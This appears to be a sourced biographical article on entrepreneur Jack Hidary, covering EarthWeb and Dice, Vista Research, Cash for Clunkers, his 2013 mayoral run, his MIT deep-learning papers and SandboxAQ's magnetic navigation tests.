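# Jack Hidary: from EarthWeb and Dice to Alphabet and SandboxAQ

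## EarthWeb, Dice and Vista Research, 1994–2009

Jack D. Hidary is an American entrepreneur and the chief executive of SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out in 2022. He became known in the 1990s as a co-founder of EarthWeb, an internet company whose shares more than tripled on their first day of trading in November 1998. He stopped running it in January 2001 and left its board in September 2002. By then he had co-founded Vista Research, a financial research firm that Standard & Poor's bought in 2005. He later promoted clean-transport policy and prize competitions, and in 2013 he ran for mayor of New York as an independent. In 2016 he started the group at Alphabet that became SandboxAQ.

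SandboxAQ sells software for drug and materials research, cybersecurity, and navigation where satellite signals fail. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, is an AI model trained mainly on text to predict what comes next. SandboxAQ instead emphasizes "large quantitative models", which train on scientific and numerical data. A quantum computer computes with quantum states and could solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers. A quantum sensor uses quantum effects to measure something very small, such as a slight change in a magnetic field. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

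Hidary studied philosophy and neuroscience at Columbia University and left without a degree. His official biography in Dice Inc.'s 2002 proxy statement, *Schedule 14A Information*, says he also helped build ColumbiaNet, the university's online service. From November 1991 to July 1994 he held a Stanley Fellowship in clinical neuroscience at the National Institutes of Health, where he helped set up a digital brain-imaging laboratory that used the internet and neural networks. He had therefore worked with an early form of the technology behind today's AI models more than twenty years before he went to Alphabet.

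### From client websites to a portal

Hidary founded EarthWeb with his younger brother Murray and the entrepreneur Nova Spivack. Biographies usually give the year as 1995, but Dice Inc.'s *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report the company filed under its later name, puts the start of operations in October 1994. Hidary began co-managing the business in January 1995, which probably explains the difference.

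EarthWeb began by building and maintaining websites and online shops for other companies. In 1996 it started developing its own sites for people who work in information technology (IT), and in 1997 it stopped doing client work. A web agency earns a fee for each project, while a portal (a site or group of sites for one kind of reader) earns money from advertisers who want to reach that reader. EarthWeb's readers had large equipment budgets to spend.

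EarthWeb built its audience partly by buying small specialist sites cheaply, according to its annual report for 1998 (EarthWeb, 1999). It paid $1.1 million in 1997 for a site that rated Java programs, then about $949,000 in all for five more sites in 1998. It also launched a subscription library with the full text of more than 3,000 technical books. The number of advertisers rose from 23 to 168 in a year, and revenue rose from $1.1 million to $3.3 million. But sales and marketing alone cost $4.5 million in 1998, more than the company's total revenue, and it lost $9.0 million.

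### The 1998 offering

EarthWeb first sold shares to the public on November 11, 1998, in an initial public offering (IPO) of 2.1 million shares at $14 each. The shares closed that day at $48.69, a gain of 248%. The Los Angeles Times article *IPOs Sparking Interest Again* called it the second-hottest IPO ever, just behind the 249% first-day gain of the internet broadcaster Broadcast.com that July. The newspaper also reported that EarthWeb had lost $5.3 million on revenue of $1.9 million in the first nine months of 1998.

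InternetNews' *Investors Appear to Love Internet IPOs Again* put the closing price at about 154 times annualized revenue. Revenue was $1.9 million in nine months, or a little over $2.5 million a year, which implies a market value of about $390 million. The share count gives a similar value, since the company had 7.9 million shares at the end of 1998, worth $385 million at $48.69 each. The next day the stock rose another 42%, to $69.25, which raised the market value to almost $550 million.

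EarthWeb's $385 million valuation was based on trading in only about a quarter of its shares, the portion held by the public, which changed hands more than five times on the first day. The company received the offer price of $14 a share, or $29.4 million before fees. The remaining first-day value of the public shares, roughly $73 million, was a paper profit for investors who had bought at the offer price.

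Buyers were paying mostly for growth. CBS News' *EarthWeb Shares Soar Again* cited an analyst who said the company expected sales to pass $37 million in 2000. It also reported that a quarter of revenue came from barter, in which sites swap advertisements without exchanging cash. Revenue in 2000 was $73.8 million, double the forecast, but about $50 million of that came from job listings and exam preparation, businesses that EarthWeb bought after the IPO. The operations that it later sold or closed, including the portal, brought in roughly $24 million.

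EarthWeb held second place for two days. On November 13, theglobe.com, which ran online communities, rose from $9 to $63.50, a gain of 606%, according to the University of Florida's *Big IPO Runups of 1975-2025* (2025). The same list includes 117 offerings that doubled on their first day in 1999, compared with 39 in the previous 24 years combined. It is fair to describe EarthWeb's debut as one of the largest in Nasdaq history as of that week, but much less so as of a year later.

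### Buying dice.com, and borrowing

In February 1999 EarthWeb bought dice.com, a job board for technology workers that dated from 1991, for about $35 million in stock and cash. It paid the sellers another $4 million in each of the next three years because the site met agreed financial targets. Job seekers posted their résumés, and recruiters and employers paid to advertise vacancies and search the database. By 2000 paid listings made up 63% of EarthWeb's revenue.

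The yearly results in the reports by EarthWeb and Dice Inc. show growth and losses rising together until the company shrank.

| Year | Revenue | Net loss | Share price, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $1.1 million | $7.8 million | not yet public |
| 1998 | $3.3 million | $9.0 million | public from November 11 |
| 1999 | $31.1 million | $34.7 million | $25.38 to $89.00 |
| 2000 | $73.8 million | $80.4 million | $4.75 to $53.00 |
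| 2001 | $56.3 million | $12.8 million | $0.44 to $8.00 |

EarthWeb needed outside money to cover losses on this scale. It raised about $25 million from a second share sale in May 1999, then borrowed $80 million in January 2000 through convertible notes that paid 7% interest and fell due in January 2005. Lenders can exchange convertible notes for shares at a fixed price, here $39.10. While the shares trade above that price, lenders have good reason to convert, which turns the debt into stock. If the shares stay below it, the company must repay the full amount in cash.

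EarthWeb's shares traded as high as $53 in the first quarter of 2000 but fell below $5 before the year ended. At the 2001 low of 44 cents a share, the stock offered for each $1,000 note was worth about $11.

The portal was using up the cash. CFO (2001), a magazine for finance executives, reported that the businesses EarthWeb was giving up lost $31.2 million on sales of $14.3 million in the first nine months of 2000. The jobs business lost $1.8 million on sales of $33.7 million over the same period and made a small profit in the third quarter. Separating the two also made commercial sense, because other technology publishers, whose readers dice.com wanted to reach, were reluctant to partner with a competitor.

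On December 26, 2000, EarthWeb completed the sale of its content sites to Internet.com, a rival publisher that soon renamed itself INT Media Group. The deal covered 14 websites and 18 newsletters, and The Register's *Internet.com buys up EarthWeb sites* reported 100 layoffs, around a third of the staff. One analyst estimated the price at $5 million to $6 million, but EarthWeb's cash-flow statement shows only $500,000 from the sale. The sites sold included the Cambridge Information Network, which EarthWeb had bought for about $8 million in February 2000.

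Hidary resigned as president and chief executive a month later, effective January 26, 2001, and became chairman of the board. Murray Hidary gave up his executive post the same day. Peter Derow, a former media executive on the board, ran the company until April, when Scot Melland took over. EarthWeb had sold its name along with the websites, and on June 13, 2001, it became Dice Inc.

### Why the job board went bankrupt

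Dice Inc. now had one main business. In 2001 it earned about $7 million before depreciation and other non-cash charges, but $6.1 million went to interest. The remainder was far too little to cover new equipment and the payments still owed to the sellers of dice.com and a smaller exam-preparation company.

Technology hiring then collapsed, and quarterly revenue fell from $17.1 million at the start of 2001 to $10.7 million at the end. In April 2002, Dice Inc. (2002) announced its eleventh straight quarter of positive EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). EBITDA was $143,000 that quarter, and interest on the notes was almost nine times that amount.

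The company tried to shrink its debt. In August 2001 it bought back notes with a face value of $8.8 million for just under $3 million, or 34 cents on the dollar. At the end of that year, buying back the remaining $71.2 million of notes at market price would have cost about $30.6 million, but Dice held only $24.8 million in cash and securities. By April 2002 it had negotiated an option to repurchase 74% of the notes, but nearly all of them were still outstanding in January 2003.

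By the end of 2002, Dice's cash had fallen to $7.5 million, against $69.4 million of notes. InternetNews' *Dice to File Bankruptcy, Going Private* (2003) reported that the company had skipped a $2.4 million interest payment and reached a deal with the investment firm Elliott Associates, whose group held about 48% of the notes. On February 14, 2003, Dice filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it rearranges its debts. Dice Inc.'s *Completion of Reorganization Targeted for mid-2003* (2003) announced the filing and reported that every noteholder who voted had backed the plan.

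Dice came out of bankruptcy on June 30. The noteholders gave up their claims in exchange for 95% of the company, and the 130 largest old shareholders split the other 5%. Melland said in Business Record's *Dice emerges from bankruptcy debt-free and optimistic* that Dice had broken even in 2002 on revenue of $33 million, despite interest of about $5 million a year.

The debt was only part of the problem. If revenue had held at its early 2001 level, Dice could probably have kept up the interest payments, though repaying the principal in 2005 would still have required new lenders or a much higher share price. But the loan was sized for a company worth several hundred million dollars, and much of it went in 2000 toward a portal that the company then sold for very little, leaving the job board with the debt.

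Hidary was chief executive when EarthWeb issued the notes, but he had left by the time of the bankruptcy. Dice Inc.'s *Form 8-K* (2002), a notice to the US securities regulator, records that he and his brother resigned from the board in letters dated September 12, 2002, five months before the bankruptcy filing, and that the company knew of no disagreement behind the resignations. He had been a director since April 1996, and his term was due to end in 2004. In spring 2002 he still owned 7.5% of the shares, worth about $1.7 million at the March price.

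### Two errors in the usual account

In December 2000, the company sold the EarthWeb trademark and said it would find another name. It announced the new name in April 2001, as InternetNews' *EarthWeb Inc. Changes Name, Reports Earnings* (2001) reported, and adopted it in June. Secondary accounts often date the change to 2000, when the company decided on it.

Some biographies make a more serious error by referring to "EarthWeb/Dice (NYSE: DHX)" as a company that Hidary led through its IPO. This confuses two offerings nearly nine years apart. Hidary led EarthWeb through its IPO in 1998, when it listed on Nasdaq under the symbol EWBX. DHX is the symbol of Dice Holdings, which listed on the New York Stock Exchange on July 18, 2007. Dice Holdings' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2007) names Melland as chief executive and gives a different federal employer number from the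 old Dice Inc.'s, so Dice Holdings is a separate legal entity. The owners had also changed. The investment firm Quadrangle Group was one of the two owners before the listing, according to *Tech site operator announces leadership changes mixed financial results*, a report in the recruiting trade publication ERE.

Even Business Record, an Iowa paper that followed Dice closely, wrote in 2007 that the shares had "once again" begun trading on the New York exchange, though they had never traded there before. The job board was the same one Hidary had bought, but other people took it public the second time.

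### Vista Research

In 2001, the year he became Dice's chairman, Hidary co-founded his next company, Vista Research, which sold conversations. His biography in Dice's 2002 shareholder document does not mention Vista.

Vista was an expert network, a firm that charges investors for conversations with people who work in an industry. For example, a fund manager considering shares in a maker of hospital scanners might want to know whether hospitals like the machines. The network finds someone who buys or operates them, arranges a phone call, bills the fund and pays the expert. The fund gets this information sooner than it would from company accounts or a broker's report. The expert may share general knowledge of the trade but not an employer's secrets, because trading on those can amount to insider dealing. Enforcing this rule is a large part of running an expert network.

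Vista's clients were institutional money managers and hedge funds, according to *Vista Research*, a page by Blumberg Capital, an early investor in the company. Vista co-founded Investorside, a trade body for independent research firms, which do not belong to investment banks with shares to sell.

Standard & Poor's, the credit-rating and financial-information business then owned by the publisher McGraw-Hill, announced its purchase of Vista in March 2005. According to its press release, Hidary was Vista's co-founder and chairman and would stay on as an adviser. Stanton Green was Vista's chief executive, the role Hidary had held at EarthWeb.

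McGraw-Hill kept Vista for four years. In May 2009 it sold the business to Guidepoint Global, a competitor with a network of 130,000 experts, and neither company disclosed the terms, according to Daily Research News Online's *Guidepoint Buys Vista Research* (2009). The only source for the price is Inex One, an online marketplace for expert networks, which puts it at $10 million to $13 million.

Hidary returned to the expert-network business in April 2009, a month before the resale, when his Hidary Group bought JP Morgan's majority stake in Primary Insight, according to Blogs@Baruch's *Bio- Jack Hidary*. That biography already describes him as "currently focused on clean energy technology and policy".

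## Transport policy, prizes and the 2013 campaign for mayor

Hidary's transport work began in 2005, when he campaigned for fuel-efficient taxis in New York with David Yassky, then a member of the City Council. By 2013 most of the city's 13,500 taxis were energy-efficient models, according to *Jack Hidary To Run For Mayor Of New York* (Jack Hidary for Mayor, 2013), the press release that launched his campaign. Between 2005 and 2013 he also helped promote a federal program that paid Americans to scrap old cars, and he joined the board of the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions.

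### Where Cash for Clunkers came from

Taxis wear out in a few years, but a private car can last two decades, and owners keep their cars longer in a recession. Hidary told Greentech Media in August 2009 that hybrid sales at the normal pace "wouldn't make a dent in greenhouse gas emissions without a faster refresh". He had read about a Texas program that gave low-income owners $3,500 toward a new car, and about a similar one in Turkey.

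Delaware had already tried paying people to give up old cars in 1992, and Illinois in 1993. In *Cash for Clunkers*, an evaluation for the Brookings Institution, Gayer and Parker (2013) credit the Princeton economist Alan Blinder with bringing the idea wide attention in the United States. He proposed a national program, with payments limited by income, in the New York Times on July 27, 2008.

Hidary sought out Blinder, who began referring questioners to Hidary. He then worked with Bracken Hendricks of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and with the research and advocacy group American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE). They presented the plan in September 2008 at the Clinton Global Initiative, Bill Clinton's forum for donors and politicians. In November, Hendricks and Hidary published an article setting out a compromise between the think tank, ACEEE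 and Hidary's group, SmartTransportation.org.

The plan nearly failed several times in Washington. Senator Evan Bayh liked it but dropped out over the cost, and Senator Ken Salazar had to give up sponsoring it when he became Secretary of the Interior. Hidary pitched it to the Obama transition team, and briefly to Joe Biden when they happened to take the same train. Dianne Feinstein, Susan Collins and Chuck Schumer took it up in the Senate. Its backers failed to get it into the 2009 stimulus bill, but a German program then raised car sales there by 20% in its first month, which helped their case. Obama signed the law on June 24, 2009.

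Most of this account comes from Hidary himself, as reported by Greentech Media, and Gayer and Parker's history of the program does not mention him. Blinder deserves the credit for making the idea widely known. Hendricks, Hidary and ACEEE can reasonably claim to have turned it into a proposal that senators would sponsor, and Hidary seems to have been one of its most persistent promoters. Congress set the final terms and dropped Blinder's income limit. Hidary recalled that allies phoned him during the negotiations to complain that legislators were weakening the bill.

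### How the program worked

A buyer took an old car to a dealer and received a voucher for $3,500 or $4,500 toward a new one, depending on how much more efficient the new vehicle was. A new passenger car had to get at least 22 miles per gallon. If it replaced another passenger car, an improvement of 4 to 9 miles per gallon earned the smaller voucher, and 10 or more earned the larger. The old car had to be drivable, less than 25 years old, and registered and insured for the previous year. The new one had to have a list price below $45,000. The dealer destroyed the old engine by running a sodium silicate solution through it, sent the car for salvage or disposal, and claimed the money back from the government.

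The rules were much easier for light trucks. For many larger pickups and vans, an improvement of only 2 miles per gallon earned the full $4,500. The program's most common swap, made by more than 8,200 owners, was an old Ford F-150 pickup for a new one. A 1990 four-wheel-drive F-150 got 14 miles per gallon and the 2010 version got 16.

Congress set aside $1 billion, meant to last from July 1 to November 1, 2009. Officials expected about 3,000 claims a day but received 22,400 a day over the first ten days, and the money ran out by July 30. Congress added $2 billion from loan guarantees for renewable energy. Hidary, who had recently founded an online solar installation company, wanted the money to come from the bank bailout fund instead and predicted that Congress would restore the guarantees.

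The program closed on August 24 after buyers had traded in 677,842 vehicles, at a cost of $2.85 billion. The new vehicles averaged 24.9 miles per gallon, compared with 15.8 for the old ones.

### What it achieved

Sales were high, but many of the buyers would have bought a car that summer anyway. Gayer and Parker drew on two studies that estimated how many sales the program added. One compared US cities with many eligible cars to cities with few, and estimated 370,000 additional sales. The other used Canada as the comparison, because it has a similar car market and had no such program at the time, and estimated 390,000. By either estimate, more than 40% of the vouchers went to people who would have bought a car during those weeks without a voucher.

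The extra sales did not last either. Cities with many clunkers sold fewer cars in the following months, and by June 2010 their total sales since the program began were nearly the same as other cities'. Dealers had also met much of the demand from existing stock, so factories had less reason to hire. The Canadian comparison implied a gain of only 2,050 job-years (one job lasting one year) through May 2010, at a cost of about $1.4 million per job-year. Other stimulus measures, such as aid to the unemployed and payroll tax cuts, cost roughly $80,000 to $222,000 per job.

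The same comparison gave a saving of 8.6 million to 28.3 million tons of carbon dioxide. After an allowance for other pollutants, each ton cost $91 to $301, well above the government's $38 estimate of the damage a ton does. That was still less than the cost per ton of the federal subsidy for electric cars. These figures leave out the energy used to scrap the old cars and build new ones early, so the true cost per ton was probably higher.

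Economists Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West reached a harsher verdict, which the American Economic Association's *A stalled stimulus* (2017) summarizes. They compared Texas households whose old cars fell just inside the program's limit of 18 miles per gallon with those whose cars fell just outside it, since the two groups should closely resemble each other apart from the voucher. The eligible households bought more new cars during the two months of the program, but the others caught up within about eight months. Eligible buyers also chose smaller, cheaper cars to meet the efficiency rule, spending about $8,000 less on average.

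The researchers estimate that the program cut national spending on new vehicles by $5 billion, so a program meant partly to rescue carmakers reduced their revenue. They put the environmental benefit at $253 per car, against an average cost to taxpayers of $4,210. The comparison is most reliable for households close to the cutoff, and the national estimate assumes that buyers elsewhere behaved like those in Texas. But the mechanism is plausible, since the rule rewarded people for choosing a Corolla over a sport utility vehicle.

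Hidary argued that the program would get old cars off the road faster, and these results weaken much of that case. The vouchers brought purchases forward by months, and the cars they paid for made up less than 1% of the vehicles on US roads. His argument is stronger on scrapping, because many of the old cars would otherwise have gone to second owners and stayed in use for years, and destroying their engines prevented that. The program was a poor stimulus, but it did cut emissions, though at a high cost, and that outcome was closer to what Hidary wanted than to what Congress wanted.

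### The Automotive X Prize

Cash for Clunkers paid people to buy cars that were already on sale. An incentive prize can instead encourage people to build something new. The sponsor sets a technical goal, leaves the method open, and promises money to whoever reaches the goal first. The sponsor pays only if someone succeeds, and teams that fail bear their own costs. Teams may also spend far more than the prize. The X Prize Foundation's first competition offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and the winning team's backer spent more than $20 million.

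The Progressive Automotive X Prize, sponsored by the insurer Progressive, offered $10 million for practical cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of gasoline, whatever fuel they used. Half the money was for a four-seat car with a range of at least 200 miles. The other half was for two-seaters with a range of 100 miles, split between cars with side-by-side seats and cars with one seat behind the other. Teams also had to meet emissions limits and show that they could plausibly manufacture the car in volume. The prizes went to the fastest cars that passed the efficiency tests.

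More than 100 teams entered, and the foundation announced the winners in September 2010. Edison2, a Virginia company, won $5 million for a very light four-seater that burned an ethanol blend and achieved about 102 miles per gallon equivalent. Li-ion Motors and the Swiss team X-Tracer each won $2.5 million for electric two-seaters. The prize showed that the target was technically possible, but none of the three cars went into mass production.

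Biographies often call Hidary a co-founder of this prize. At most, this means that he helped get the competition started, because the X Prize Foundation already existed and ran the contest itself. His role at the foundation is easier to establish: Jack Hidary for Mayor lists him as a member of its board. Board members oversee an organization's strategy and finances rather than running its contests day to day. The press release mentions his work on taxis but not the automotive prize.

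The Hidary Foundation has also funded cancer research, and Hidary has supported Trickle Up, a nonprofit that helps very poor people start small businesses. When he ran for mayor, he cited Trickle Up as evidence that he knew how to create jobs.

### Running for mayor

Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire entrepreneur, was finishing his third and last term as mayor of New York in 2013, and Hidary hoped to succeed him as another businessman from outside the parties. Chalkbeat reported in June that Bloomberg's former press secretary, Stu Loeser, had advised Hidary. Hidary announced his candidacy on July 17 and said he had already raised more than $450,000, which his campaign called a sign of strong support from New York voters. More than $300,000 had come from Syrian Jews, the community he grew up in, according to The Forward's *Jack Hidary's Longshot Bid for New York Mayor Divides Syrian Jews*.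 Some activists in the community were annoyed because they had hoped to back someone with a better chance.

Independent candidates in New York collect signatures to get on the ballot and choose their own party names. Hidary used two, "Jobs and Education" and "Common Sense". His campaign filed more than 37,000 signatures for the Jobs and Education line, almost ten times the 3,750 it needed, according to PR Newswire's *Jack Hidary blasts past required petitions to get on ballot* (2013). The Liberal Party, whose first two nominees had withdrawn, considered endorsing him but chose nobody.

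He campaigned mainly on jobs and schools. He wanted small loans, shared offices and mentoring to spread the growth of lower Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn to the rest of the city. In schools he wanted less testing, more freedom for principals, and more teamwork and creative projects. He also campaigned on broadband and suggested a car-sharing hub at Hudson Yards, the new district on Manhattan's West Side (The Real Deal, *Meet the mayoral candidate who thinks Hudson Yards should be a car-sharing*, 2013).

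Hidary presented himself as the man behind the job site Dice.com. In the New York City Campaign Finance Board's official voter guide, which prints what candidates supply, he called Dice.com "my first company" and listed his former job as chairman and chief executive of "Dice.com (NYSE: DHX)". He never ran the company listed as DHX, and later biographies contain the same mix-up. In its first press release, his campaign went further and said he had co-founded the site, which EarthWeb had actually bought. BuzzFeed News added a correction to *The New York Mayoral Candidate You Probably Haven't Heard Of* to clarify his relationship with some of the businesses it named.

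Few voters knew of Hidary. He told BuzzFeed News that he had 75% name recognition, but no public poll supported this, and the reporter who followed him around the 9/11 Memorial saw nobody who seemed to recognize him. After the September primaries, he had raised only just over $450,000 and spent about $50,000. He took no part in the two televised debates between the Democrat, Bill de Blasio, and the Republican, Joe Lhota.

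On November 5, Hidary finished fifth with 3,640 of 1,087,710 votes (0.33%), about a tenth of the number of signatures on his petition. De Blasio won with 73%. The New York City Board of Elections' *Statement and Return Report for Certification* (2013) lists 1,630 votes for Hidary in Brooklyn, his best borough. Twelve of Brooklyn's 21 assembly districts, which include the area around Ocean Parkway where he grew up, produced all but 160 of those votes.

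### Limits on a candidate's own money

Hidary had joined the city's voluntary matching program, which *A National Model Faces New Challenges* (Marton, 2013) treats as an example for the rest of the country. The city adds public money to small donations from residents, and in return candidates accept limits on what they raise and spend. In 2013 a mayoral candidate in the program could give his own campaign up to $14,850, three times the $4,950 limit for ordinary donors. A candidate who stayed out of the program could spend as much of his own money as he liked, as Bloomberg had done.

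The limit mattered for Hidary, a multimillionaire who had chosen to take part. BuzzFeed News cited a New York Times report that he was spending his own money on well-connected advisers, including Kenneth Gross, Bloomberg's former campaign finance lawyer.

In a case involving Sal Albanese, who had run in the Democratic primary that year, the Campaign Finance Board explained why it fines candidates who break the rules on using their own money. According to a ruling published by the New York State Courts, it argued that the restrictions stop wealthy candidates from outspending less wealthy ones, and that without a fine, candidates might "loan" their campaigns money and expect no consequences. Hidary won few votes for the money he raised, which by September came to about $450,000 from all sources, or about $124 per vote.

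## The Alphabet research group and SandboxAQ, 2016–2026

Hidary started his group at Alphabet in 2016. Google already had a team building quantum computers. Hidary's researchers instead looked for algorithms and uses for such machines and wrote software libraries for ordinary programmers, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Alphabet's Second Secretive Quantum Computing Team Working on Algorithms & Applications*, a summary of a 2020 Wired report. Hidary told Wired that hardware was interesting, but "it's really software that gets the majority of the value creation".

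Accounts of Hidary's career sometimes place the group at "Alphabet X". X, formerly Google X, is the laboratory where Alphabet develops ambitious long-term projects, which it calls moonshots. Papers that Hidary co-wrote in 2018 give his affiliation as "Alphabet (Google) X", and job listings called the team "X Quantum". But X said in response to the Wired report that it had no quantum moonshot and that Hidary's effort was separate, working alongside teams at X and across Alphabet, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Alphabet's 'X Quantum' Team Not a Moonshot Project Says X*. By March 2022 the group had operated outside X for almost two years, according to TechRadar's *Alphabet spins off its quantum computing arm*.

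The group therefore probably had some formal tie to X until about 2020 and none afterwards. Calling it an Alphabet group is accurate for the whole period. SandboxAQ's company overview attributes the phrase "moonshot spinout" to media coverage and explains that it indicates an origin at X. That explanation is consistent with the group's early affiliation, but not with X's own statement about moonshots.

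### The papers with Poggio

In 2017 and 2018 Hidary worked with Tomaso Poggio and others at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines on why large neural networks do well on data they weren't trained on. Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it fits a set of examples. According to classical statistics, a model with more weights than examples may overfit, meaning that it memorizes the examples and fails on anything new. Large networks can memorize, since they reach zero errors on training images even when researchers scramble the labels. Yet with correct labels the same networks do well on new images, and adding more weights does not seem to hurt.

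Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, looked for the answer in gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights that reduce the error. Many settings of the weights can fit the same examples perfectly. In a simple linear model, gradient descent tends toward the setting with the smallest weights, which also separates the classes by the widest margin. The researchers argued that a deep network behaves like a linear one once it gets close to a perfect fit.

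To test this, they trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, until it made no training errors. Then they added random noise to the weights after every 100 passes through the data. The training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) recovered each time, but the weights grew and the loss on new images kept rising. The theory predicts this, because gradient descent does not reverse a change that leaves the fit to the training data intact. They describe their formal rigor as that "of a physicist (not a mathematician)".

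*Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018), a second paper, offered a proof that, for the kind of loss generally used in classification, the weights in each layer settle into the smallest arrangement wherever training starts. The proof covers only what happens near one particular solution and does not identify which solution training will find. It also requires smooth functions, while the networks in question have kinks, which the authors conjectured was a technicality. Hidary is the last of six authors on this paper and one of three contributors listed after "with" on the earlier one.

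### The "surprising linear relationship"

*A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (Liao, Miranda et al., July 2018), with Hidary as fourth of five authors, compared networks that finished training with zero errors on the training images but performed differently on new ones. The researchers trained some networks for 30 passes on images with a share of the labels swapped, then for 80 passes on correct labels. They started others from larger random weights. The networks that had seen more swapped labels, or had started with larger weights, did worse on new images. Plotting test loss against training loss showed no apparent relationship.

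They blamed the way the loss works. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure, falls when the network gets more answers right, but it also falls when the network grows more confident in answers that are already right. In the networks they studied, scaling up a layer's weights scales up the scores without changing which class wins:

f(W₁, …, W_K; x) = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_K · f(W̃₁, …, W̃_K; x)

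Here f is the network's output for an image x, W₁ to W_K are the weights of its K layers, and ρ₁ to ρ_K are the sizes of those weights. W̃ is a layer's weights divided by their size. Training can push the loss toward zero by increasing the ρ values, without improving accuracy.

So the researchers removed those factors. They divided each layer's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gave every layer a size of 1, and then recalculated both losses. The networks classified every image as before, but the plotted points now fell almost perfectly on a line. For one group of three-layer networks, the test loss was 0.836 times the training loss plus 0.377, with an R² of 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect fit. They concluded that classical theory worked if the loss was measured properly, and they advised practitioners to monitor the normalized loss during training. They presented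 this as contradicting an influential 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization".

An appendix makes the result look less surprising. Normalizing shrinks the scores almost to zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average top score fell from about 60.6 to 0.027. With ten classes and nearly equal scores, cross-entropy loss must be close to the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303, which is the loss from guessing. Every point on the plots is therefore near 2.303 on both axes. Putting 2.303 into the fitted line gives 0.836 × 2.303 + 0.377 = 2.302, so the line passes almost exactly through the point where both losses equal 2.303. The slope therefore mostly determines the intercept.

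If normalization pushes training and test losses toward the same value, they will be close together whatever the network has learned. In one example from the paper, a network trained on random labels made no errors in training and did no better than chance on new images, yet its two normalized losses nearly matched. The authors replied that the remaining differences, though tiny, were reproducible and far larger than rounding error. That is a fair defense of using the normalized loss to rank networks, since those with lower values generally made fewer mistakes, though the authors acknowledged that they could not prove this would always hold.

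The MIT group returned to the subject in *Theory III* (2019) and *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019). Elsewhere, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li gave the margin idea stronger support in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). But when Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors across thousands of networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), many of those based on the size of the weights did badly. The idea that gradient descent favors certain solutions has held up better than the idea that a network's performance can be predicted from its weights.

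### The textbook and the spin-off

Hidary also wrote *Quantum Computing: An Applied Approach*, a Springer textbook that teaches the subject through working code as well as mathematics. A second edition came out around April 2022, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Jack Hidary*. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Jack Hidary*, calls the book one of the leading textbooks in the field and mentions undergraduate, PhD and corporate courses that use it. The biography also repeats the mistake about "EarthWeb/Dice (NYSE: DHX)", so its praise of the book deserves some caution.

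Alphabet spun off the group in March 2022 as an independent company, SandboxAQ, with 55 employees in Palo Alto. Hidary remained chief executive, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became chairman. The first customers included Vodafone Business, the Mount Sinai hospital group and SoftBank Mobile, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet Spins Out Quantum Company*. Quantum computers were not yet commercially useful, so the company planned to start with products for ordinary computers, including post-quantum cryptography.

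### Nearly a billion dollars from investors

SandboxAQ described its launch funding only as "nine figures". In February 2023 news reports put the amount raised at $500 million, which is probably a running total that includes the launch money. Paladin Capital Group's *Sandbox AQ* dates that firm's first investment to May 2022, so investors were still joining after March.

By October 2024 the company was seeking a valuation of $5 billion. It closed its Series E funding round in April 2025, raising more than $450 million. The investors included Nvidia, BNP Paribas, the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio and Google, whose parent, Alphabet, had spun the company off three years earlier. If the $500 million does include the launch round, private investors had put in about $950 million by then.

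Domain-b's *US awards $500 million to SandboxAQ for chipmaking materials research* (2026) gives SandboxAQ's valuation as $5.75 billion. That figure most likely dates from the Series E, which the company still listed as its latest round in February 2026. It is based on what investors paid for a minority of the shares in a private sale, so it does not change daily with public trading, as EarthWeb's value did in 1998.

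### Finding a position from magnetism

More public test results exist for SandboxAQ's navigation system, AQNav, than for any of the company's other products. Rocks in the Earth's crust contain different amounts of magnetic material, so the magnetic field varies slightly from place to place. Geologists have mapped these variations across much of the world. AQNav uses quantum sensors to measure the field during flight. Its software removes the magnetic noise from the aircraft's engines, wiring and metal, then compares the remaining signal with the map to estimate the aircraft's position.

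While one magnetic reading could match thousands of places, a series of readings along a flight path matches far fewer, especially when combined with an inertial system, which tracks an aircraft's motion from its last known position but drifts over time. The method needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it as they can GPS, but it depends on a good map and on ground with enough magnetic variation to recognize.

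The US Air Force gave SandboxAQ a research contract in January 2023. That May, SandboxAQ's sensor flew on a C-17 transport plane. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *MagNav Project Successfully Demonstrates Real-Time Magnetic Navigation* credits a joint Air Force and MIT team with the first real-time magnetic navigation on a US military aircraft, on those same flights. SandboxAQ was the team's commercial partner.

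AQNav itself guided a C-17 flying from Charleston, South Carolina, on July 18, 2024. Sovada and Ferrara (2024), in *SandboxAQ Completes Major AQNav Milestones with the USAF*, reported that it had "exceeded its objectives" but gave no accuracy figure. The Air Force gave one in Joint Base Charleston's *JB Charleston demos real-time Quantum Magnetic Navigation technology* (2024), reporting that the system placed the aircraft to within one nautical mile (1.85 kilometers) on three of the five segments flown. That was a good result for an early flight, though the system did not achieve that accuracy on the other two segments.

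The best data come from tests with Acubed, Airbus's innovation center in Silicon Valley. A small Beechcraft Baron flew more than 150 hours between 200 US airports, using a public magnetic map and no special shielding. The Quantum Insider's *SandboxAQ and Acubed Achieve Progress in Magnetic Navigation* carries the results:

| Distance from true position | Share of flight time |
|---|---|
| Within 550 meters | 64% |
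| Within 1,852 meters (one nautical mile) | 95% |
| Within 3,704 meters (two nautical miles) | 100% |

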